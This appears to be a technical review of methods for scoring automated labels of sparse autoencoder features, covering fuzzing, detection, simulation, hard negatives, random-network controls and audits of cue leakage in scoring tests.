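|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | no estimate | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | $3,600 | 1 | 0.60 |

The price for simulation assumes that the scorer predicts all of a passage's activations at once. This requires the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which companies selling closed models don't provide. Predicting one token at a time costs $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even the cheap tests cost more than writing the labels. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million labels at $200, while fuzzing a million labels at the price above would cost about $6,800.

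Fuzzing scores agree most closely with simulation scores because both mainly test whether the label identifies the right tokens. Most SAE activations are zero, so simulating a feature mostly means predicting where it fires. Surprisal and embedding scores agree much better with each other (0.79) than with simulation scores, probably because both respond to the topic of the whole passage.

The same label can score well by one method and poorly by another. One Gemma feature had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits the label, but only 0.43 on detection, because so many passages contain a linking verb. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked web address is much easier than predicting which parts of it activate the feature. The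 label for a feature that fired on "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences that contain "plus" can be about anything. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

The correlation with human ratings supports fuzzing, but the raters could miss labels that were too broad. The top rating was for a label that "describes the activation of the tokens", so the raters were apparently looking at passages in which the feature fired. A rater who sees only such passages would give the top rating to the overly broad label "the word 'cold'".

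### Better examples and bigger models

Labels written only from the strongest activations helped the scorer reject non-activating passages, but they were often too narrow. One feature fired strongly on "buffer", and its top excerpts led to a label about things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations also included "buffs" and the television character "Buffy", and a label that covered them raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93.

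For another feature, the wider sample led to a worse label. The strongest excerpts were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the resulting label scored 0.89 on detection. When given a random sample, the labeller produced a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, little better than guessing. Across about 500 features, the wider samples scored slightly higher, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 for sampling by decile and 0.73 for top excerpts only. The test passages came from all ten deciles. The advantage of the wider samples would not have appeared if the passages had come only from the top decile, as most do in simulation.

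A larger labeller helped up to a point. The median fuzzing score was 0.70 for labels from Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for those from Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.75 for those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labels that a person wrote for 100 of the features also scored 0.75, but they scored higher than any model's on simulation (0.36 against 0.30 or less). The models date from 2024, and the prompt had been tuned for Llama.

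Changing the scorer moved the median score about as much as changing the labeller did. The median was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer and 0.76 with either larger model. Scores from different scorers are therefore not comparable.

Using the same labeller and scorer throughout, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for the features of the large Gemma SAE. Gemma's neurons reached 0.59, even when the team counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. A random label gets 0.51. The higher score for features fits OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-4 could label mixtures of neurons better than single ones.

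### Hard negatives

Random non-activating passages seldom expose a label that is too broad, as the example of "2000" and "2001" showed. If the labeller had written just "the word 'cold'" for the invented feature, detection would reveal the mistake only if one of those passages happened to contain a phrase like "a cold morning" or "a cold drink".

A tester can use the SAE to collect hard negatives automatically, without knowing in advance to search for a word such as "cold". Features with similar decoder directions often respond to related things, so the tester finds the feature whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to the target's. The hard negatives are the passages in which this neighbour fires and the target does not.

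If the neighbour of the illness feature fires on cold weather, 50 hard negatives might all use "cold" in the weather sense. A scorer given the label "the word 'cold'" would accept all 50, along with every activating passage, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. With the correct label, the scorer could tell the negatives from the activating passages.

EleutherAI tried this in the first version of its code but confined the results to an appendix, because it had not properly accounted for neighbours that fire together. Paulo and colleagues still only proposed hard negatives as an improvement. By November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* was using them as one part of a routine check. In that study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral's Mistral-Small-24B graded each other's labels. The table gives the average AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features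 in ordinary SAEs.

| Model with the features | Qwen labels, random negatives | Qwen labels, hard negatives | Mistral labels, random negatives | Mistral labels, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
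| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The scorer ranks an activating passage above a non-activating one nearly four times in five with random negatives, and about two times in three with hard negatives. Most of Qwen's lead over Mistral as a labeller also disappears with hard negatives, which suggests that the lead came from distinguishing activating passages from unrelated text.

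The study was mainly about a fault in SAE training. In some models a few enormous activations dominate the rest, and an SAE uses some of its features to reproduce them. These features look like the most important ones in the model. The proposed correction handles the dominant direction separately so the SAE doesn't have to learn it. For the 100 most important GPT-2 features, the correction raised AUROC with random negatives from 0.47 to 0.73 when Qwen wrote the labels, and from 0.67 to 0.72 when Mistral did. With hard negatives and Mistral's labels, AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.62. The other evidence for the correction is strong, but a reader who saw only one of these comparisons could conclude that it made labels far better or made no difference.

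A low score on hard negatives can come from the feature rather than the label. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs that split a concept arbitrarily, so that two features fire on different mathematical terms for no discernible reason. A label such as "mathematical terms" will then fail on hard negatives, but there may be no short label that would pass.

### What a high score leaves open

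A label with a high detection or fuzzing score predicts where the feature activates in text like the test text, but new text written to fit the label may not activate the feature. EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels, none of the passages activated the feature.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports a similar test, in which a model wrote new passages intended to activate each feature. Eight features had an automated score above 0.9 but did not fire on any of their new passages. Three of the eight may have stayed inactive because the passages began immediately with the text meant to activate the feature. Other features fired reliably on new text but had automated scores of 0.6 or less. Most of these looked interpretable to the researchers who inspected them, so a low score is a weak reason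 to discard a feature.

### Do scorers agree with people?

An automated scorer replaces a human reader, so its predictions should match a person's. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this while evaluating a new way to train SAEs. Three annotators looked at the activating passages of 30 features, wrote their own labels, and predicted whether each feature would fire on 15 new passages. Their predictions matched those of the automated scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time. The annotators' scores for the features agreed less closely with GPT-5-mini's, with correlations ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators and averaging 0.74.

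The match rate is high partly because the passages were easy. Jin and colleagues print one example, a feature for round shapes. Five of its 15 passages mention something round or circular, and nine have nothing to do with the label. Only one, about the eleventh "round" of a racing championship, is at all hard to judge. The correlation is lower because the features' scores hardly differed. GPT-5-mini's scores averaged about 0.92 for most of the SAEs, and one changed answer out of 15 moves a feature's score by nearly 0.07, so a dozen disagreements per annotator were enough to change the features' ranking. On this evidence, GPT-5-mini can replace a person in judging clear cases, but the study had too few difficult passages to show whether it can do so for near misses.

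### Scoring a feature with no label

When a label scores badly, the labeller may have missed a clear pattern, or there may have been no pattern to find. Detection and fuzzing cannot distinguish these cases because they assess the feature only through its label. Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the label from the evaluation in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

In their main test, intruder detection, a judge reads five excerpts. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. Markers highlight the activating words in the four and random words in the intruder. The judge tries to pick the intruder, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. For the "cold" feature, four excerpts might mention people with colds while the fifth describes a bridge repair. The judge can pick out the bridge excerpt without describing what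 the other four have in common.

If judges find the intruder reliably but the feature's label scores poorly on detection, the label is probably the problem, and relabelling is worthwhile. If they can't find the intruder, the excerpts probably share nothing a reader could recognise, and a new label won't help. Kim and colleagues built an interactive tool for sorting failures in a similar way. Its users decide whether the labeller missed a pattern in the words or the context, or whether the SAE produced a feature with no coherent pattern.

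Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a very small language model with 135 million parameters. They picked the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84, though features tended to look slightly less interpretable from Claude's results. The scores that use labels correlated less well with the human results, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Some of that gap is expected, because fuzzing and detection are different tasks from the one that Claude and the people did.

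They also tried a version in which all five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder activated it at a different strength. When the intruder was one of the weakest excerpts and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations of the same feature must often look different, which helps explain why labels written from the top excerpts fail to describe the rest.

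Intruder detection has the same weakness as detection with random negatives. The bridge repair example is easy to rule out whether the feature responds to illness, to the word "cold" or to small talk, so a good score doesn't show how precise a label could be. The random markings might also reveal the intruder if the marked words in the other four examples are all of one kind. 56 features of one tiny model are also a small basis for conclusions about the features of large models.

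### Training a small model to label and score

Delphi saves money by asking the scorer easier questions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, kept simulation but trained a small model to do it cheaply. They labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. The method would work equally well on SAE features.

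Their simulator is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that they fine-tuned on labels, passages and real activations. It has learned the task, so its prompts can be short, without instructions or examples. The simulator made it practical to write many candidate labels for each neuron and keep the best. One neuron fired on fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". Among its candidate labels, "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08 and a list of the fragments themselves scored 0.86.

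Choi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned it to produce the best one directly. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the fine-tuned model's results with 50. For the full set of neurons, they generated 25 candidates per label. The run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A quarter of that went on simulation, which works out at roughly $23 per 100,000 candidate labels graded. Delphi's estimate for ordinary simulation is $3,600 for the same number of labels, but it assumes 100 passages per label, whereas Choi and colleagues used 25.

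The resulting labels had an average simulation score of 0.61 on 100 random neurons, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert who could revise them after seeing the simulator's scores. The simulator had been trained on labels similar to the automated ones, which could have raised their scores. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, and the automated labels still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. Each score is based on 20 of the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones, so the scores are biased towards broad labels, as OpenAI's are. People who used the labels in Transluce's tools found that they needed more precise ones, particularly for steering.

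Fine-tuning also creates a risk that Delphi's untrained scorers don't have. A simulator may learn to associate a phrase with an activation pattern even if no human reader would, and labels containing that phrase would then score well without telling people anything. Choi and colleagues suggest training the simulator on the activations that people would predict from a label, but this would bring back some of the human work the method was meant to save.

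Transluce later published a fine-tuned simulator that also grades labels by correlation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models explained their own internals better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable.

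## Scores for random networks and randomised autoencoders

An AUROC of 0.8 shows that a label predicts where its feature fires much better than chance. It does not by itself show that the SAE has found a concept the model learned in training, though many readers take it as evidence of that. To check, researchers need a random control, in which they run the same labelling and scoring on a network that has learned nothing. If labels for that network also score 0.8, the score cannot be evidence of learning.

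### Comparing with random networks instead of guessing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. A scan contains so many spots that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

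The salmon result disappears once the analysis allows for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a harder version of the problem, in which a result is far better than chance but no better than the result for a randomised network. It proposes running the whole method on the real network and on $B$ random ones with the same architecture, then computing

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

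where $T$ is the real network's score, $T_b$ is the score of random network $b$, and the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well. If the real network beats all of 20 random ones, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on linear probes for BERT, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but so did probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. The probes on the real BERT were not significantly better than those on the copies at any layer, although the gap widened in the later layers. Words like "terrible" can presumably still be detected after passing through random weights.

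Randomising all of a network's weights tests whether training made any difference. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, tests whether the trained layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain.

### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, ran random controls on SAE labels. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

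- one with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- one with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained embeddings;
- the original Pythia weights from before the first step of training;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE using Delphi. The main scoring method was fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves of the trained network and the three random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scoring gave similar results. Random networks scored relatively poorly at the smallest model sizes, but the gap with the trained networks narrowed as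 the models grew. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

Labels fail for the noise control, even though it keeps all of Pythia's trained weights, but succeed for a fully random network. The random network still has a fixed vector for each token, so the word "papers" always enters it in the same form and an SAE can devote a feature to it. In the noise control, "papers" enters in a different form each time.

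The features that Heap and colleagues print from random networks fit this explanation. In its strongest examples, one feature always activates on "papers", and others do the same on "trainers", "tasks" or "small". In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion of the paper's first version, a researcher pointed out that such single-token features are the easiest to label and score, since the scorer only has to look for one word. Another participant blamed the evaluation methods and bet that SAE features from random networks were much worse than those from real language models.

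Some labels make features sound more sophisticated than they are. One feature of a random network fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label describes nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. Someone reading only the label might conclude that the random network had a concept of authority.

### Token entropy

To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues took the examples used to write its label and added up the feature's activation on each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives each token $t$ a share $p_t$, and the token entropy is

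$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained networks, average entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality.

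The entropy measure is more useful when combined with the label's score. In random versions of the largest Pythia model, labels scored lower for features that were spread over more tokens. The trained model had some features with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that the labeller had found something that many different tokens had in common. These features are the best evidence in the study that training made a difference, but they are not visible in an average over 100 features.

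Trained models also have many single-token features. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million features from five models and found that single-token features were concentrated in layer 0. Comparing a trained model with a random control at an early layer may therefore show little difference, even if the trained model learned a great deal in later layers.

Heap and colleagues describe their entropy analysis as preliminary, and it can mislead. A feature that fires on "cold" only when the word means an illness has an entropy near 0, even though identifying that meaning requires context. A feature that fires on every capitalised word has high entropy but represents something simple.

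### Why random networks have features to label

A random layer can scramble its input without destroying the structure that an SAE looks for. Suppose that an activation vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, $D$ holds the direction of each feature and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

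The features now have new directions, $WD$, but their strengths $z$ are unchanged and therefore just as sparse, so an SAE trained on the output could still recover the features.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with one such step, and SAEs then needed fewer active features to describe the vectors with the same accuracy. In another test, noise passed through the random network also looked fairly sparse. Random networks may therefore create some of the structure themselves, but the study doesn't establish how much comes from the network and how much from the text.

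Trained embeddings contain a lot of structure before any layer has processed them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on Pythia-160M in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes explained about 45% of the variation using the embeddings alone, and still about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was highly significant. If the trained layers had been compared with guessing instead, they would have appeared to supply all the geographic information, most of which was already in the embeddings.

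### Tests that separated trained from random networks

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had tried a random control in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), one of the first large studies of SAEs on a language model. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features fired on single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations for them that made much sense. From reading the features, the team concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens does. This agrees with the token entropy results from larger models.

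Board games allow a stricter test because the rules determine the position after every move, so a program can check whether a statement such as "there is a knight on f3" is true at any point. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on language models that had learned to continue transcripts of chess and Othello games. For each statement, they found the feature that predicted it with the highest F1 score, then averaged these scores. Heap and colleagues summarise the random control as showing that SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained chess models than from random ones.

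Heap and colleagues suggest that language behaves differently from chess because a concept like "serendipitous" is rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare on the board. SAEs are designed to find rare features, so language suits them even when the network is untrained. The test may matter just as much. A chess transcript lists moves but never shows the board, so a network has to keep track of the position to represent it, whereas a label about "papers" can get a perfect score without the network keeping track of anything.

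### Planted features

Testing an SAE on a random network shows what it finds when the network has learned nothing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the opposite case, in which the features exist and the experimenter knows all of them. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation vector by summing about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four designs of SAE, each also with 3,200 features, and looked for the decoder direction most similar to each planted direction.

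When all the planted features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which picks the largest activations across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, found only three directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the data, so they had found different directions that approximated the data reasonably well.

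Features in real networks vary greatly in frequency. In a second version of the test, the most common planted features occurred in about 6% of the vectors and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the planted features and the others only 7 to 9%.

The low recovery percentages are less worrying because nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which account for most activations. Feature frequencies in the test were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale covering 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for roughly $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all activations. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE that recovers only the most common 8% would still be little use to someone looking for a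 rare feature.

The planted features also occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered them best. But with real activations, TopK had no such advantage over the partly random SAEs described next.

### Partly random autoencoders

A real language model has no planted features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE would do if part of it could not learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared ordinary ones with three restricted versions:

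- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, which fixes the random weights that determine what each feature responds to, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and graded the labels by detection, using 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. Labels for ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90 accuracy, compared with about 0.87 for the soft-frozen SAEs. Some of the restricted SAEs' labels were fairly abstract, such as one about words expressing kindness. Labels for the frozen encoder were much worse, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

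The table gives the results of the other tests for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Editing measures whether changing feature activations can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
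|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract says that the restricted SAEs match ordinary ones, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the version with a soft-frozen decoder, and neither version does as well on the other test. Across all models and layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30.

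An SAE can still learn a lot with a completely frozen decoder, because its encoder trains normally on the activity of a trained model. The encoder decides when a feature fires, which is what the label describes, so it's not surprising if the features have accurate labels. The result is still a problem for anyone who treats the decoder direction as the model's own representation of the labelled concept. The frozen encoder is the better control for the firing patterns themselves, and its label scores fell sharply.

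The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction it initially had nothing to do with. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given direction has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting point. This rules out a close match with an arbitrary feature of the model, but it leaves room for a substantial partial one.

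One of the tighter limits tested required a minimum similarity of 0.95, so a feature could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one. Under this limit, explained variance dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Small movements therefore seem to be enough for most of the performance on editing and probing. The comparison did not include label scores, which came from a single training run and used random non-activating passages. Hard negatives might have separated the ordinary SAEs from the soft-frozen ones.

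*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has narrowed its conclusion since its first abstract, which suggested that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract listed by ICML in 2026 says that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and the paper now calls itself a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better, because an SAE may well find real features even if the usual scores can't prove it.

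### Accurate, learned and used

The label "the word 'papers'" can be accurate for a feature of an untrained network. A reader can use it to predict where the feature will fire, and no random control can make it false. But training did not create the feature, and an untrained network makes no sensible predictions for it to contribute to. Most label scores measure only whether a label is accurate. Whether the model learned the feature and whether it uses the feature are separate questions.

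A random control can help with the second question, but equal average scores don't mean that none of the trained network's features are learned, and Heap and colleagues explicitly avoid that conclusion. It is more informative to look for accurately labelled features that have no counterpart in the random networks, such as features that respond to many different tokens with something in common.

Even in a trained network, whether a feature appears may depend on the random values an SAE starts from. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only these starting values, and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the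 labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Far fewer labels for unstable features got perfect detection scores.

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. So the region may reflect something real in the model, even though the individual features, and therefore their labels, depend on the run.

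They also measured how much the two groups matter to GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often. Losing the stable features still harmed GPT-2's predictions much more, which is evidence about which features the model uses as well as which are learned. Bricken and colleagues make the related point that an SAE's training includes no information about what the rest of the model does with the activations. If raising a feature labelled "Arabic script" makes the model write Arabic, the SAE's training alone cannot have produced that match between label and effect.

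Failing to find an effect is harder to interpret, since a parallel pathway can mask the loss of a feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. An experimenter who switched off only one unit at a time would therefore conclude that the network used neither. Comparing the network with random ones wouldn't correct this mistake, nor would collecting more data from the same experiment. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that A can affect it.

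## How test items and pipeline settings shape the score

Random controls change the network or the SAE but not the test. Two audits from 2026 looked for problems in the test itself. Chen measured how high a simple rule can score without the label, using only traces of how the test was built. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured how much a feature's score moves when a researcher changes one setting, such as the text corpus or the labeller.

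### Counting the marks

In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. The fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 features typically have 20 passages that activate the feature (positives) and five that don't (negatives). Both kinds need marks, because otherwise the scorer could tell them apart by whether they had marks.

In a positive, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. A negative has no activations to go by, so the code marks a fixed number of random tokens. That number is the average count of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. The count includes active tokens below the 30% threshold, so negatives usually have more marks than positives.

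Suppose the illness feature from earlier has an activation of 10 on "cold", 2 on "on" and 1 on "flight" in "I caught a cold on the flight". Only "cold" reaches the threshold of 3, but all three tokens are active. If the other positives are similar, every negative gets three marks.

| Passage, with marked tokens in bold | Marks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| I caught a **cold** on the flight | 1 | yes |
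| my **cold** lasted a week | 1 | yes |
| the **committee** adjourned **until** **Tuesday** | 3 | no |

If every positive passage has one mark and every negative has three, someone who has never seen the label can get every answer right by counting the marks. This also happens with real features. For GPT-2 feature 24047, every positive has one mark and every negative has two, so counting the marks gives the right answer on all 25 passages.

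Chen applied the counting rule to 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features of one GPT-2 SAE. Negatives averaged 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored these runs when given the label.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the rule uses the number of marks on the negatives in each run, which scorers aren't given. Chen therefore tried rules that don't need this number. One accepts a passage if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. Another accepts a passage if its marks form a single unbroken span. The table compares these rules with the stored scorers on the GPT-2 runs and on 27 runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B.

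| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Count marks, knowing the negatives' number | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| Language-model scorers with the label | 0.838 | 0.794 |

Chen found the two middle rules after looking at the data, which makes their scores optimistic. To check them, Chen fixed both rules, wrote down the test in advance and ran it on 500 new GPT-2 features. The rule based on the run's maximum scored 0.902 and the single-span rule scored 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the stored scorers. The Gemma sample is too small to determine whether either rule beats the scorers there.

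Neuronpedia kept the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the published code. It is unknown which version of the code Neuronpedia was running. But the code also shuffles the passages into an order that depends on the random seed and the number of marks in the negatives, so the stored order can be used to check the rebuilt counts. The rebuilt procedure reproduced that order in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked, but in only 18% of them when Chen changed the number of marks by one. The rebuilt counts are therefore very likely correct.

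Updating the code would not have solved the problem. The current version of Delphi, which Chen reimplemented from its source, always marks the same position in negative passages. In a 32-token passage, this is the 25th token, which is marked in only 4.3% of positive ones. Rejecting every passage where that token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

### The position of the peak and the order of the passages

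Most of the stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cut them around the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the peak is on the ninth token, in the middle. That token is nearly always marked in positive passages but almost never in negative ones, where the code resets its random number generator each time and so keeps marking the same few positions. Accepting a passage whenever its middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. This would fall to 0.880 if the marks in the negatives were truly random.

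The position of the peak also affects simulation, where the scorer predicts the activation on every token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others, for every passage and feature, gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. The same prediction has a correlation of 0.003 in the Gemma runs, because they use 127-token passages in which the peak can be anywhere.

OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL neurons contain a different cue, the order of the passages. Each neuron's file lists the five passages with the strongest activations before the five random ones. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest, and got an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons. GPT-4 got 0.160 when it simulated activations from its own labels. GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, so it could not have used this cue. But the result shows that knowing which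 passages strongly activate a neuron is enough to score 0.2, even without knowing which tokens do.

To separate the two kinds of knowledge, Chen splits the correlation into a part between passages and a part within them:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average from its activations and predictions, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer gives every token in a passage the same value, its predictions don't vary within passages, so its correlation can be at most $\eta$. For the 400 neurons, $\eta$ averages 0.288. A label that names the topic of the top passages deserves some credit, but we can't tell from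 a single correlation how much of the score comes from identifying the topic.

The split matters when researchers compare scorers. On these neurons, Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that difference came from telling passages apart and 0.010 from telling tokens apart.

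### Do language-model scorers use the cues?

The stored scorers did much worse than the counting rule, which suggests that they weren't counting. Chen checked this by comparing positives within the same run. The two main scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, were no less likely to accept positives that had as many marks as the negatives. Gemini accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. For Llama the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. If passages with an off-centre peak are simply harder to judge, Llama should have had more trouble with them too.

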